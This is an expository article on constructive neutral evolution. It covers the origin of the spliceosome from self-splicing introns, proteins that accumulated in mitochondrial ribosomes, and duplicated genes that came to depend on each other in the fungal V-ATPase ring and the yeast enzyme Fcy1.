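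No one has found such an ancestral system. Stoltzfus judged the question relatively hard to answer because it concerns a single event, whereas deletions under a guide happened thousands of times and left a pattern to study. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues think selection probably improved the machinery's accuracy later, which may have allowed still more Ts to disappear from the genes. If so, today's enzymes are poor evidence of what the first ones were like. The neutral model explains how a cell with this machinery could become dependent on it, but how the first working combination of enzymes came together is still conjecture.

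## The spliceosome and the mitochondrial ribosome

Nobody has found the ancestor of the trypanosomes' editing enzymes, but biologists know much about the spliceosome's origin. In animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, introns interrupt many genes. The spliceosome cuts the introns out of the RNA copy and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* (Vosseberg and Snel, 2017) describes the spliceosome as a machine of five small RNA molecules and over a hundred proteins.

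Researchers have compared the spliceosomes of distantly related organisms and inferred that the last common ancestor of all cells with nuclei already had many introns and a spliceosome with the five RNAs and about 80 proteins. The spliceosome therefore gained most of its parts before the lineages that have it today split, and no living species preserves the stages in between. Biologists have to work out the steps from the spliceosome's parts and from simpler systems that may resemble its early stages.

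### Introns that remove themselves

Group II introns, which occur in bacteria, some archaea, and some mitochondria and chloroplasts, need no spliceosome. Their RNA folds into six regions, called domains, and cuts itself out. One domain encodes a protein that helps the RNA fold and can insert copies of the intron elsewhere in the genome.

Vosseberg and Snel consider the evidence that nuclear introns descend from group II introns overwhelming. The same two chemical reactions remove both kinds of intron, and some of the spliceosome's small RNAs resemble particular domains of the group II intron. U6 closely resembles domain V, which holds the two metal ions that catalyze the reactions, and in experiments each can replace the other. U5 resembles part of domain I, and U2 resembles domain VI. The remaining two RNAs, U1 and U4, match no domain and probably have a different origin. The largest and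 most conserved protein in the spliceosome, Prp8, descends from the protein that group II introns encode. In one plant family, a group II intron moved from the mitochondria to the nucleus and became an ordinary intron that the spliceosome removes.

Cells therefore seem to have started with introns that each removed themselves and ended up with many passive introns and one shared machine that removes them. Stoltzfus divided this change into three processes and argued that none of them had to bring a benefit.

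### An intron in pieces

At least one intron had to break up into separate RNAs. A rearrangement of the DNA could do this by moving half of an intron to another place in the genome, so that the cell copied the two halves separately. Such a break would normally ruin the gene, but the halves of a group II intron can pair up and carry out the splicing reaction as before. Because the break does so little harm, it can spread by drift. An intron has one unbroken form and can break in many places, so breaks should accumulate.

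Stoltzfus could cite evidence from both experiments and living organisms that group II introns can work in pieces. When researchers cut these introns in the test tube, the pieces reassembled and worked. When they deleted a region, they could restore the reaction by supplying the missing piece as a separate molecule. In one experiment, U5 RNA partly made up for the loss of the matching region. Some genes in plant mitochondria and chloroplasts have a break inside a group II intron. In the chloroplasts of the green alga *Chlamydomonas*, one intron of the gene *psaA* is in at least three parts, and the middle part is an RNA made from its own small gene. That RNA has much the same role as one of the spliceosome's small RNAs.

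The excess capacity here is the ability of the intron's pieces to reassemble. This ability depends on the structure of the whole intron, so the cell couldn't discard it as it could an unused guide RNA. Vosseberg and Snel also describe an experiment in the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*, in which researchers split an intron and found that the pieces could still work together. That intron was whole until they cut it, so its ability to work in pieces can't be an adaptation to being split.

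### Introns that rely on another intron's pieces

A free piece can also serve other introns. Suppose a cell has a hundred group II introns, and a rearrangement has turned the domain V of one of them into a separate RNA. If a mutation damages domain V in any of the others, the free copy can replace it, so the mutation does little or no harm. Mutations damage a precisely folded RNA far more often than they repair it, so over time many of the introns should lose their own working domain V.

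These losses make the original break hard to reverse. While only the broken intron uses the free piece, a second rearrangement could rejoin the intron's parts and leave the cell as it was. Once 50 other introns rely on the piece, the cell needs it until every one of them has regained what it lost or disappeared.

The chloroplasts of the single-celled organism *Euglena* have introns that look like the product of such a process. They are related to group II introns but lack most of the structure they would need to remove themselves. Researchers suspect that they rely on separate RNA fragments instead. Vosseberg and Snel extend the argument to the protein that group II introns encode. If the protein from one intron helps others to fold, the others can lose their copies of its gene. Eventually, an intron would need little more than short signals that the shared machine can recognise. Sequences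 that never came from group II introns could then become introns, and each new one would increase the cell's need for the machine.

It is still unclear why no one has found a group II intron in a nuclear genome. Decay could have eliminated the original ones, but mitochondria in some species still have such introns, and new copies could in principle reach the nucleus. Biologists have suggested that group II introns disrupt nuclear genes too badly, or that the nucleus has too little magnesium for them. Vosseberg and Snel find neither reason sufficient, partly because an intron that landed outside a gene should not disrupt one. Something other than the slow loss of unused parts may therefore have kept these introns out.

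### Proteins that the introns came to need

To explain how the spliceosome also acquired proteins, Stoltzfus drew on Lambowitz and Perlman's idea that introns came to depend on proteins they had bound by chance. Such a protein would replace some of the internal contacts that held the RNA in its working shape, without having to make the reaction faster or more accurate.

Accidental binding of this kind is easy to find. Several *E. coli* ribosomal proteins help a virus's introns remove themselves in the test tube, although *E. coli* strains generally have no such introns. Many of the spliceosome's proteins also clearly descend from proteins that already handled RNA. Snu114 is related to a protein that moves the ribosome along messenger RNA, and the closest relatives of Brr2 mostly help break down RNA.

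A ring of seven related proteins surrounds each small RNA. The seven arose when a single gene duplicated repeatedly, and a later round of duplication produced a second version of the whole ring. In several species, some pairs of these duplicated genes have an intron at the same position. The simplest explanation is that the intron was there before the gene duplicated. If so, cells were already removing introns when the rings had fewer kinds of protein, so a simpler spliceosome must have worked.

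Reconstructions differ on the order of the other events. Vivek Anantharaman and colleagues proposed that ring proteins joined the introns while the introns could still remove themselves, and that the introns decayed afterwards. William Martin and Eugene Koonin proposed that the introns decayed first and that the cell then had to recruit fragments and proteins to help them. The first order fits the neutral account, and the second fits the view that the additions repaired a defect. The events are too old, and the surviving spliceosomes too similar, for direct evidence to settle the order.

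### CYT-18, a more recent case

In the bread mould *Neurospora*, the comparable events are recent enough for biologists to infer their order. The protein CYT-18 usually attaches the amino acid tyrosine to a transfer RNA, one of the molecules that deliver amino acids to the ribosome. It also helps to remove group I introns, a second family whose members can often remove themselves. Only one large branch of the fungi has versions of this protein that help with introns. Baker's yeast belongs to a branch that separated before this ability evolved, so its version gives some idea of what the ancestral protein could do.

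Researchers first thought that CYT-18 bound introns because parts of the introns resemble transfer RNA. A crystal structure then showed that its main domain binds introns on the side opposite the one that binds transfer RNA, using short segments that the yeast protein lacks. This surface had evidently evolved to bind introns, so it could not explain how CYT-18 first came to bind them.

Lamech, Mallam and Lambowitz (2014), in *Evolution of RNA-Protein Interactions*, looked for that first contact by measuring how tightly parts of the two proteins bind different RNAs. They recorded the concentration of protein at which half the RNA was bound, so a lower figure means tighter binding. The tail domain of CYT-18 evidently binds almost any RNA, since it bound everything they tried at 57 to 64 nanomolar, including three group I introns, a group II intron and a string of 30 Us.

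The yeast protein can't help to remove introns, yet it bound a group I intron at 430 nanomolar and a group II intron at 440. The main domain of CYT-18 binds the introns it recognises about as tightly, at 200 to 590 nanomolar. Without its tail, the yeast protein bound neither intron detectably. Lamech and colleagues concluded that the ancestral protein probably stuck to introns through its tail before any intron needed the protein. A mutation that weakened an intron's structure could then have made this binding necessary. This conclusion brought Lambowitz back to something close to the 1990 proposal.

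Loose binding was not enough for every intron in the experiments. A hybrid of the main part of CYT-18 and the yeast protein's tail removed an intron that does not need the tail, though more slowly than normal CYT-18, but it could not remove an intron that does. That second intron has probably depended on CYT-18 for a very long time and may have lost much more of its own structure since the dependence began. The neutral account requires only that loose binding could make up for the first small defect. To test this, researchers could put a mild defect into an intron that still removes itself and see whether the yeast protein rescues it.

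Lamech and colleagues attribute only the beginning of the process to chance. They think selection then favoured changes in both partners, including the six segments that the splicing proteins have and the yeast protein lacks, because these changes made splicing more efficient. The better the protein held the introns, the more defects the introns could tolerate, and these neutral changes in turn made further beneficial ones possible.

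### Speed, defence and regulation

Biologists who favour selection have proposed that the added parts made the spliceosome faster, more accurate or more stable. Stoltzfus cites measurements suggesting that the spliceosome is slower than group II introns, which also splice rapidly at temperatures that disrupt the spliceosome. These measurements count against the idea that splicing got steadily better from the start, but they can't exclude improvements along the way, because they compare the finished spliceosome with its intact ancestor. Selection would have acted on differences between each version and the one just before it, so a new protein could have improved a spliceosome that was already worse than a group II intron.

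In a second group of explanations, the spliceosome evolved as a defence against introns. As group II introns multiplied, spread into genes and lost their clear boundaries, the early cell would have produced many faulty proteins. Selection would then have favoured any new component that helped to remove introns. In some versions, it would also have favoured the nucleus, which keeps unfinished messenger RNAs away from the ribosomes.

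This argument can explain how harmful introns first spread, because an intron that copies itself can become common even if it slightly harms its host. It explains less well the spread of introns that had already broken down, since an intron that can't cut itself out can't easily copy itself either. Vosseberg and Snel prefer the neutral account because it doesn't require a stage when cells were worse off. They concede that such a stage was possible, since early populations were probably small enough for harmful changes to spread by drift.

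Small populations matter to the neutral account too. Michael Lynch, a population geneticist, has pointed out that every added part is one more thing that mutations can break. Suppose a mutation at any of a thousand DNA letters would destroy a new protein, and each letter mutates once in a billion generations. Such mutations then eliminate about one in a million of its carriers' lineages per generation, equivalent to a selection coefficient of −0.000001. The addition is effectively neutral only if the effective population size is well below a million. A hundred such proteins together reduce fitness about a hundred times as much, but they can still spread one by one, because selection acts on each as it arrives.

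Some researchers infer that early populations were small partly from the fact that introns and duplicated genes became fixed in them. To that extent, their estimate isn't independent evidence that drift could also have built the spliceosome. Others infer small populations from an early acquisition of mitochondria, but the timing of that acquisition is disputed.

A third proposal is that some of the spliceosome's helper proteins spread because they made gene regulation richer. A spliceosome can join a gene's exons in different combinations, so that one gene yields several proteins. This process, alternative splicing, is most common in animals. The families of proteins that help the spliceosome recognise exons and introns have grown in animals and plants. One of them, the SR family, typically has about 20 members in flowering plants, ten in animals and two or three in single-celled organisms.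 If the proposal is right, alternative splicing should have increased as these families grew. Vosseberg and Snel find that it may have done so in animals but not evidently in plants.

In the neutral account, a larger set of helper proteins allowed mutations to weaken the signals that mark an intron's ends, and the cell then needed the helpers to find the ends. Regulation can't explain why the spliceosome first became complex. The spliceosome already had about 80 proteins in the last common ancestor of organisms with nuclei, long before the multicellular animals that use alternative splicing most. W. Ford Doolittle, in a published review of Vosseberg and Snel's paper, remarked that introns did not enter that ancestor's genome for an advantage that would come more than a billion years later.

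### Spliceosomes that shrank

In several lineages the spliceosome has become simpler. The red alga *Cyanidioschyzon merolae* appears to lack U1 RNA and the proteins specific to it, yet it still removes introns. The parasite *Giardia lamblia* also lacks many of the usual proteins. The parts that both species have kept correspond to the spliceosome's catalytic core. A few other single-celled organisms seem to have lost every intron and the whole spliceosome.

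Many organisms also have a second, less common spliceosome, which removes its own small class of introns. Lineages have lost it at least nine times. Some of the introns that needed it vanished, while others acquired mutations in their signals that let the main spliceosome remove them. Neither change required an intron to regain the ability to remove itself.

A dependency can end without a mutation that restores independence, because the dependent part can be lost or come to rely on another helper. This is an important gap in the simple argument for a ratchet, which compares only the many mutations that deepen a dependency with the few that restore independence. Vosseberg and Snel report that genomes with fewer introns tend to have spliceosomes with fewer parts. Losing a protein that only some introns need would still be disastrous in a genome with thousands of introns, but when only a handful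 remain, perhaps none of them needs it, and the cell can lose it without harm.

Doolittle, one of the five biologists who popularised the ratchet, found it much easier to imagine how the spliceosome became complex than how it could have become simpler. Vosseberg and Snel attribute its simplification in organisms such as yeast and *Giardia* to selection for small, economical genomes, and conclude that its complexity is not truly irremediable. Doolittle suspected that selection may matter less than biologists tend to believe, both in building complexity and in dismantling it. Nobody has measured whether losing introns was beneficial or merely harmless in these lineages, so their reduced spliceosomes don't settle the disagreement.

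The alga's lack of U1 may also be a clue to how the spliceosome grew. U1 has no counterpart in group II introns, and the *Cyanidioschyzon* spliceosome works without it. Both facts suggest that U1 was a late addition. If so, the alga's spliceosome returned to something like an early stage by losing U1.

### Extra proteins in the mitochondrial ribosome

Mitochondria descend from bacteria and still make a few proteins with their own ribosomes. A ribosome has two subunits, each with a core of RNA surrounded by proteins. The bacterial ribosome has 54 proteins. Mitochondrial ribosomes usually have more, even though they make far fewer kinds of protein (eight in yeast and 18 in trypanosomes).

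The figures below come from a talk by Burger (2024). *Andalucia* is a free-living single-celled organism whose mitochondria have kept unusually many bacterial features. *Diplonema* is a marine relative of the trypanosomes.

| Organism | RNA of small subunit (letters) | RNA of large subunit (letters) | Proteins | Proteins shared with bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Andalucia* | 1,250 | 2,570 | 75 | 52 |
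| Yeast | 1,570 | 3,290 | 84 | 51 |
| *Trypanosoma* | 611 | 1,150 | 122 | 34 |
| *Diplonema* | 380 | 910 | 130 | 36 |

The mitochondrial ribosome of *Trypanosoma* has 88 proteins that bacterial ribosomes lack, and that of *Diplonema* has 94. These two also have by far the shortest RNAs, which suggests that proteins have replaced lost RNA. Yeast fits this pattern less well, because it has longer RNAs than *Andalucia* but also more added proteins (33 versus 23).

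Mitochondria might tolerate such ribosomes because they make so few proteins, since selection could be weaker on a machine that makes eight proteins than on one that makes thousands. *Mitochondrial ribosomes in apicomplexan and trypanosomatid parasites* (2026) raises a difficulty for this idea. Chloroplasts in land plants encode only 70 to 80 proteins, probably fewer than the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of organisms with nuclei did. But chloroplast ribosomes have gained just four proteins since they descended from bacteria, while that ancestor's mitochondrial ribosomes had already gained 26. Making few proteins may be necessary for a ribosome to grow in this way, but it can't be sufficient.

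### Which came first, the protein or the damage

Petrov, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Patching Fosters Divergence of Mitochondrial Ribosomes*, argue that mutations in the RNA weakened the ribosome and that proteins then patched it. Each lineage had different proteins available, so each ended up with different patches. Petrov and colleagues also argue that constructive neutral evolution probably produced features that became fixed without adding any new function. Van der Sluis and colleagues (2015), in *Parallel Structural Evolution of Mitochondrial Ribosomes and OXPHOS Complexes*, compared these ribosomes with the protein complexes that mitochondria use to release energy from food. According to Speijer's summary of their work in *Comparing Early Eukaryotic Integration of Mitochondria and Chloroplasts* (2020), extra proteins compensate for destabilising mutations in both the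 ribosomes and the complexes.

"Compensate" and "patch" don't specify whether the RNA loss or the protein came first. If the RNA lost a segment before the protein joined, the protein was a repair. If the protein was already attached, it could have presuppressed the loss. The finished ribosome looks the same either way, with a protein where the RNA used to be.

Comparing species can sometimes show whether a protein was gained before or after a loop of RNA was lost. Suppose two species both have the protein in place of the loop, and a third species branched off earlier. If the third has both the protein and the loop, the protein probably came first. If it has neither, the loop was probably lost first. If it has the loop but not the protein, both changes happened on the same branch, and the comparison can't show which came first.

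Van Esveld and Huynen (2018), in *Does Mitochondrial DNA Evolution in Metazoa Drive the Origin of New Mitochondrial Proteins?*, found that new mitochondrial proteins appeared in animals at the same time as the mitochondrial genome changed. They call this a chicken and egg problem, because a new protein could have permitted the change in the genome or the change could have made the protein useful. Animal mitochondria accumulate mutations quickly, which is a reason to think the DNA changed first, but van Esveld and Huynen say that a convincing case would need the same pattern in other lineages that accumulate many slightly harmful mutations. *Structural basis of LRPPRC–SLIRP-dependent translation by the mitoribosome* (2024) reports that LRPPRC and mS31, two proteins that help deliver messenger RNA to the ribosome, first appeared at the root of the animals, and that parts of the ribosomal RNA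 were lost at the same point, so the order is again unclear.

The single-celled ciliate *Tetrahymena* provides evidence from outside the animals. Tobiasson and Amunts (2020), in *Ciliate mitoribosome illuminates evolutionary steps of mitochondrial translation*, determined the structure of its mitochondrial ribosome and found 46 proteins that are specific to mitochondria. Yet the ribosome's RNA has changed little, with about 7% missing and 3% added. If proteins joined mainly to repair damaged RNA, a ribosome with so little damage should have fewer of them. Tobiasson and Amunts conclude that something other than RNA loss must also drive the changes.

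Tobiasson and Amunts also found RNA losses without compensating proteins. In one region of the large subunit, human mitochondria have lost segments of RNA and have two proteins in their place. *Tetrahymena* has lost less of that region, leaving a flexible stub with no protein attached. It has also lost a small RNA called 5S from the top of the large subunit, with no substantial replacement. Tobiasson and Amunts interpret this as an intermediate stage, after the ribosome lost RNA and before it gained a protein to compensate.

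That reading supports the order of events proposed by repair, but it also raises the question of why repair would have been needed. *Tetrahymena* is a living ciliate, not an ancestor of animals, and nothing suggests that it is acquiring the missing protein. If its ribosome has worked without one, losing the RNA may have done little harm, and selection would then have favoured a replacement only weakly, if at all. The protein may also have been present once and later lost. The ciliate shows that a ribosome can lose RNA without a protein to compensate, which makes it harder to assume that proteins at such sites in other species were added for that purpose.

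The green alga *Polytomella magna* provides a clearer case of a protein that may have been present before an RNA was lost. *Structure of a mitochondrial ribosome with fragmented rRNA* (Tobiasson, Berzina and Amunts, 2022) reports that the alga's mitochondrial ribosome still has a reduced 5S RNA, stabilised by a protein called mL40. This protein also occurs in mitochondrial ribosomes that have no 5S RNA, including *Tetrahymena*'s. If the common ancestor of these organisms had mL40, as its wide distribution suggests, the protein was already in the ribosome when some lineages lost the RNA, which is the order presuppression requires. But this would fully support the neutral account only if mL40 made the loss harmless, which the structures alone can't establish.

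The RNA of the alga's ribosome is also in 13 separate fragments. They assemble into a working ribosome much as the pieces of a broken intron come together in the first step of the spliceosome's origin. Proteins can split in a similar way. In *Tetrahymena*, three separate proteins do the work of a single bacterial protein at the site where messenger RNA enters the ribosome. The genes for two of them are in the nucleus, and the third is in the mitochondrion. The cell now has to make three proteins and bring them together, instead of making just one.

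Some added proteins had other functions before they joined, or still have them. According to *Analysis of translating mitoribosome reveals functional characteristics of translation in mitochondria of fungi* (2020), a fungal mitochondrial ribosome has lost one segment of RNA and displaced another, and the protein mL67 makes up for these changes. mL67 also helps copy and repair mitochondrial DNA. Like CYT-18, it could have bound RNA by accident before anything depended on it, but no one has shown that it did.

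Even a protein that clearly joined before the RNA was lost may have joined because it was useful. One of the extra proteins in *Tetrahymena* sits at the exit through which new proteins leave the ribosome, and resembles a bacterial protein that guides them to membranes, so it may have been beneficial from the start. Finding that a protein came first therefore counts against the idea that it was added to repair the loss, but can't by itself distinguish a neutral addition from a beneficial one. To do that, researchers would need to rebuild the ancestral parts and compare how well they worked with and without the added protein. This is far more practical for a complex of a few proteins than for a ribosome with dozens.

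## Duplicated genes that come to need each other: a fungal proton pump and a yeast enzyme

Duplicated genes are a common source of spare capacity, and their products are often small enough for researchers to rebuild and alter piece by piece, which is much harder with a ribosome. Errors in copying DNA sometimes leave a cell with two copies of a gene, and occasionally an organism's whole genome doubles. The two copies do the same work at first, so a cell could lose either one without harm. Mutations should therefore soon destroy one copy, yet many pairs have survived for tens of millions of years.

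### Why one copy should disappear

Suppose that mutations destroy a gene copy at a rate of *u* per generation. As long as the other copy works, such a mutation is neutral, and neutral changes accumulate at the rate at which they arise. Either copy can be the one to go, so the chance that a pair has lost a member after *t* generations is about

1 − e^(−2*ut*)

If *u* is one in a million, the chance is 86% after a million generations and 99.995% after five million. Force, Lynch and colleagues (1999) explain in *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* that this holds when the population size multiplied by *u* is below about 0.01, which here means fewer than 10,000 individuals. In much larger populations, selection against individuals that have lost both copies can slow the loss.

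The geneticist Susumu Ohno argued in 1970 that a spare copy can occasionally escape this fate. Because the other copy still does the original job, the spare is free to accumulate mutations, which may by chance give it a useful new function. Selection then preserves both copies. But harmful mutations are far more common than beneficial ones, so most spares should be ruined before they gain a new function. Biologists call this problem Ohno's dilemma.

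Real genomes keep more duplicated gene pairs than this reasoning predicts. Force and colleagues cite fish that still have 30–75% of the pairs created when their ancestors' genomes doubled 50 to 100 million years ago. The clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* has kept about half of its pairs for 30 million years, and maize has kept 72% for 11 million. Baker's yeast, with about 6,000 genes, still has 551 pairs from a duplication some 100 million years ago, according to the University of Minnesota's *When two are better than one*.

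New functions could explain some of these survivors. But Stoltzfus calculated that in a fish, 15,000 to 30,000 spare genes would each have had to gain a distinct new function within the few million years before mutations destroyed them. Some pairs may instead have survived because cells came to need the double dose of protein. Force and colleagues object that most of the genes studied in these lineages have lost one copy in some related species with the same doubled genome, so a single copy is evidently enough in those species.

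### Dividing one job between two genes

In 1999, Stoltzfus proposed that harmful mutations can preserve a pair of duplicated genes as well as destroy it, as did Force and colleagues. Force and colleagues started from the fact that many genes have several jobs, with separate stretches of DNA that switch the gene on in different tissues. In the fruit fly, a region of 120,000 DNA letters controls where the gene *cut* is active. Mutations there fall into five groups, each affecting the gene's activity in different tissues.

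A gene may have one switch for the liver and one for the brain. After the gene duplicates, a mutation can destroy the liver switch of the first copy. The second copy still works in the liver, so the mutation is neutral and may spread by drift. Another mutation can then destroy the brain switch of the second copy, which is also harmless because the first copy still works in the brain. The animal now needs both genes to do what one used to do. Force and colleagues call this process subfunctionalisation, and none of its steps requires a beneficial mutation.

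They also worked out how often it should happen. Let a gene have *z* switches, each of which mutations destroy at a rate *u*ᵣ, and let mutations in the coding region, which specifies the protein, destroy the whole copy at a rate *u*꜀. The first change to spread leaves both copies in existence if it hits a switch and not a coding region, which has the probability

*zu*ᵣ / (*u*꜀ + *zu*ᵣ)

The damaged copy can now lose its coding region or any of its other *z* − 1 switches. The intact copy can't lose its coding region or the switch that the damaged copy lacks, because selection would remove such a mutation. It can lose any of the other *z* − 1 switches, and if it does, the organism needs both copies. The chance that this is the next change is

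(*z* − 1)*u*ᵣ / (*u*꜀ + 2(*z* − 1)*u*ᵣ)

If the gene has two switches, each as easy to destroy as the coding region, the chance of keeping both copies is 2/3 × 1/3, or 22%. With more switches, the damaged copy may lose several before the intact copy loses its first, and these longer sequences of losses add to the chance of keeping both.

| Switches per gene | Each as easily destroyed as the coding region | Each a tenth as easily destroyed |
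|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 40% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 61% | 9% |
| 10 | 81% | 23% |

*Chance that a duplicated pair survives by subfunctionalisation.*

The model can therefore account for the high survival rates of duplicated genes in fish and frogs if genes have many independent switches that mutations hit often. If mutations hit the coding region much more often than any one switch, as seems likely for many genes, the model explains only a minority of surviving pairs. It also assumes that each switch is either intact or useless and that losing one doesn't affect the others.

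Stoltzfus's version works even for a gene with a single function. It relies on mutations that reduce a gene's activity without eliminating it. If each copy starts with one unit of activity and the organism needs one unit in total, one copy might fall to 0.6 and the other to 0.7. Together they still supply 1.3 units, but neither is enough alone, so selection preserves both.

Stoltzfus and a colleague, O. C. Feeley, simulated this process in populations of 100 individuals with one set of genes each. An individual died if its two copies had less than one unit of activity in total. Mutations destroyed each copy at a rate of two in a million per generation, and other mutations partly disabled it by multiplying its activity by a random number between zero and one. Without these partial losses, nearly every pair soon lost a copy. When partial losses were between half and four times as common as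 complete ones, roughly 10–30% of pairs became permanent within a few million generations.

The simulation shows that the process can work, but its assumptions are favourable. The population is only 100, and a loss of activity has no effect on fitness until the total falls below the threshold. *The limits of subfunctionalization* points out that neutral variants take longer to spread in large populations, so the process should be rarer there. Stoltzfus's model also makes the testable prediction that in surviving pairs, each copy's activity should have fallen by about half on average. Pairs that survived because one copy gained a new function would not be expected to show this pattern.

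### A ring that came to need a third protein

Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, tested whether losses of this kind made a real cellular machine more complex. The V-ATPase pumps protons across membranes inside cells, which makes some compartments acidic. It includes a ring of proteins that turns in the membrane. In animals and most other organisms with nuclei, the ring has two kinds of protein, Vma16 and Vma3. In fungi it has a third, Vma11, and the pump fails without it. Vma3 and Vma11 are paralogues whose ancestral gene duplicated before the last common ancestor of living fungi, about 800 million years ago.

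The researchers used 139 modern sequences to calculate the most probable sequences of the ancient proteins, then made genes for them and put these into baker's yeast. They reconstructed the single protein that existed before the duplication (Anc.3-11), its two descendants (Anc.3 and Anc.11), and the ancestor of Vma16.

Yeast without a working ring can't grow on a medium with extra calcium chloride, so the researchers used growth on this medium to test whether an ancient protein worked. They removed one or more of the yeast's own ring genes, added ancestral ones, and spotted a series of dilutions of each strain on plates of the medium. They also used a dye that marks acidic compartments to check that the pump itself was working.

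Anc.3-11 restored growth in yeast that lacked either Vma3 or Vma11, and partly restored it in yeast that lacked both, which neither modern protein can do. With the ancestral Vma16, it also restored growth in yeast that had lost all three ring genes. In these tests, then, a ring made from two kinds of ancient protein could do the work of the modern ring, which has three. Of Anc.3-11's two descendants, Anc.3 could replace only Vma3 and Anc.11 could replace only Vma11. Yeast without Vma3 and Vma11 needed both descendants to grow fully, so after the duplication each copy had lost something that the other kept.

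They lost the ability to fit next to certain neighbours. Finnigan and colleagues describe a ring of six proteins in a fixed order: one Vma16, one Vma11, then four copies of Vma3. Neighbours meet at three kinds of interface, called R, P and Q. Vma16 meets Vma11 at R. Vma11 meets the first Vma3 at P, as does each Vma3 with the next. The last Vma3 meets the other side of Vma16 at Q.

The researchers then tethered each ancestral protein to one side or the other of Vma16, which fixed its place in the ring. Anc.3-11 worked on both sides, so it could form all three interfaces. Anc.3 worked on the side where it formed Q but not on the side that required R. Anc.11 worked on the side where it formed R but not on the other side, where it had to form Q with Vma16 and P with a Vma3. It had therefore lost the ability to form at least one of those two interfaces.

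Next they looked for the mutations responsible. Anc.3-11 underwent 25 amino acid changes on the way to Anc.3 and 31 on the way to Anc.11. The researchers introduced the changes that are strongly conserved in modern fungi into Anc.3-11 one at a time. A single change on the Anc.11 side, V15F, which replaces the amino acid valine with phenylalanine at position 15, abolished the protein's ability to replace Vma3. A single change on the Anc.3 side, M22I, greatly weakened its ability to replace Vma11. One historical mutation in each copy was thus enough to produce most of the division of labour. Other mutations must have completed it, because the protein with M22I could still replace Vma11 to some extent.

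Several other historical changes made the ancestral protein worse when the researchers introduced them alone. One, N88T, impaired the protein's ability to replace either modern protein, yet Anc.3 carries N88T and still works. Other changes in Anc.3 must compensate for it, which is an example of epistasis. This suggests that undoing a single mutation today might not restore what the ancestor could do.

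Finnigan and colleagues conclude that simple losses are enough to explain the third protein, without any new function. The experiments support this well, because they start with an ancestral protein that could do both jobs and end with two proteins, neither of which can. They don't show that drift spread the mutations. V15F also improved the protein's performance as Vma11, so selection may have played a part. That improvement might instead be an artifact of testing in modern yeast, which has had hundreds of millions of years to adapt to Vma11. A mutation that makes an ancient protein more like Vma11 could help it in modern yeast without having helped it when the mutation first arose.

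The growth test is also too coarse to show that any difference in fitness is small enough to be effectively neutral. It can show only that a strain grows about as well as normal yeast. Finnigan and colleagues say that specialisation may have raised fitness, though they found no evidence that Vma11 has any function that Anc.3-11 lacked. They also say they don't know how general their result is.

Later work found that the ring has ten proteins, not six (*Structural and Functional Diversity of Two ATP-Driven Plant Proton Pumps*). The yeast ring contains eight copies of Vma3, one of Vma11 and one of Vma16. *Cryo-EM structures of intact V-ATPase from bovine brain* reports nine copies of the Vma3 type and one of the Vma16 type in cattle. The yeast ring still has one extra kind of protein, so the increase in complexity is the same. The growth tests don't depend on the number of proteins. The tethering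 tests concern only which proteins can sit beside Vma16, so their results should also hold as long as Vma11 has the same neighbours in the larger ring.

### Breaking both copies of an enzyme

The ring shows what happened in one lineage, but not how many other pairs of mutations would have had the same effect. The neutral account depends on that number, because if only a few rare combinations can make two copies need each other, mutations will nearly always destroy one copy first.

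Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024), in *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, measured this for Fcy1, an enzyme of baker's yeast that turns cytosine into uracil. Two identical Fcy1 proteins join to form the working enzyme, a homodimer. If the gene duplicates and the copies diverge, one protein of each type can join to form a heterodimer. Marchant, Cisneros and colleagues, in *The role of structural pleiotropy and regulatory evolution in the retention*, found that when the gene for a self-pairing yeast protein duplicates, the proteins made from the two copies often keep binding to each other. Kwon, in *Duplicated Genes May Reduce Resilience in Yeast*, reports that some duplicated yeast proteins fail when the cell loses their partner.

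Fcy1 suits the experiment because researchers can select either for or against its activity. It converts the antifungal drug 5-FC into a poison, so only cells with a broken enzyme grow well in the drug. The yeast strains in the experiment couldn't make their own uracil, so when the medium contained cytosine but no uracil, they grew only if the enzyme worked.

The team made nearly every possible single amino acid change in Fcy1, in yeast of both mating types, and grew the cells in 5-FC for about 24 generations, which left a collection of broken enzymes. They mated the two groups so that each cell carried two differently broken copies, as it would after a duplication followed by one damaging mutation in each copy. They then grew the mated cells in the cytosine medium and sequenced the genes of 2,304 colonies.

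Cells with two broken copies could grow if the two proteins compensated for each other. The researchers found 207 pairs that did so, almost half of them more than once, from independent matings. In 192 of the 207 pairs (93%), both mutations were among 16 of the protein's roughly 158 positions. Most of these 16 positions lie near where the two proteins touch or near the active site, where the reaction takes place. These figures come from the February 2024 preprint. *Science* published the study later that year. *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition* (Chou, Houghton and colleagues, 2024), a commentary on the *Science* version, gives the same total and percentage.

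To check the result, the team rebuilt 18 of the mutant genes and tested all 324 combinations. They recovered 24 of 27 pairs from the original screen and found three new ones, so the list of 207 is probably incomplete. They also tested mutations that only weakened the enzyme and found that these could also compensate for each other.

### How two dead enzymes make a working one

The team determined the detailed structure of one such pair. In the mutant E64V, valine replaces a glutamic acid that the active site needs for the reaction. In M100W, the bulky amino acid tryptophan replaces methionine at position 100.

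Each of the two proteins in the enzyme has its own active site. During the reaction, a short helix at the end of the protein closes over the site, then opens to release the product. The tryptophan in M100W blocks the partner protein's helix. M100W therefore disables its partner's active site but not its own, whereas E64V disables only its own.

| Pair of proteins | Active site of the first protein | Active site of the second protein |
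|---|---|---|
| M100W with M100W | stuck open | stuck open |
| E64V with E64V | lacks the glutamic acid | lacks the glutamic acid |
| M100W with E64V | works | stuck open and lacks the glutamic acid |

In the mixed enzyme, both defects fall on the same active site, which leaves the other site working. The crystal structure confirmed this, with one site locked open and the other able to close normally. When the researchers purified the proteins from bacteria, none of the five mutants they tested was active alone, but all the pairs that had compensated for each other in yeast were active together.

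The two proteins don't preferentially bind each other. If they are equally abundant and bind equally well, half of the enzymes in the cell will be mixed and the rest will be inactive homodimers. Each mixed enzyme has only one working site, so about a quarter of all sites would work. The purified mixtures were indeed less active than normal Fcy1. Després and colleagues suggest that cells may still grow normally because other steps in the pathway limit the rate at which they make uracil.

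This mechanism also explains why many combinations work. If one copy's active site is already inactive, many mutations in the other copy that harm only that site will do no further damage. Of the 207 pairs, 148 include a mutation that probably abolishes the enzyme's own chemistry, and each of 13 amino acids at position 64 gave at least one working pair.

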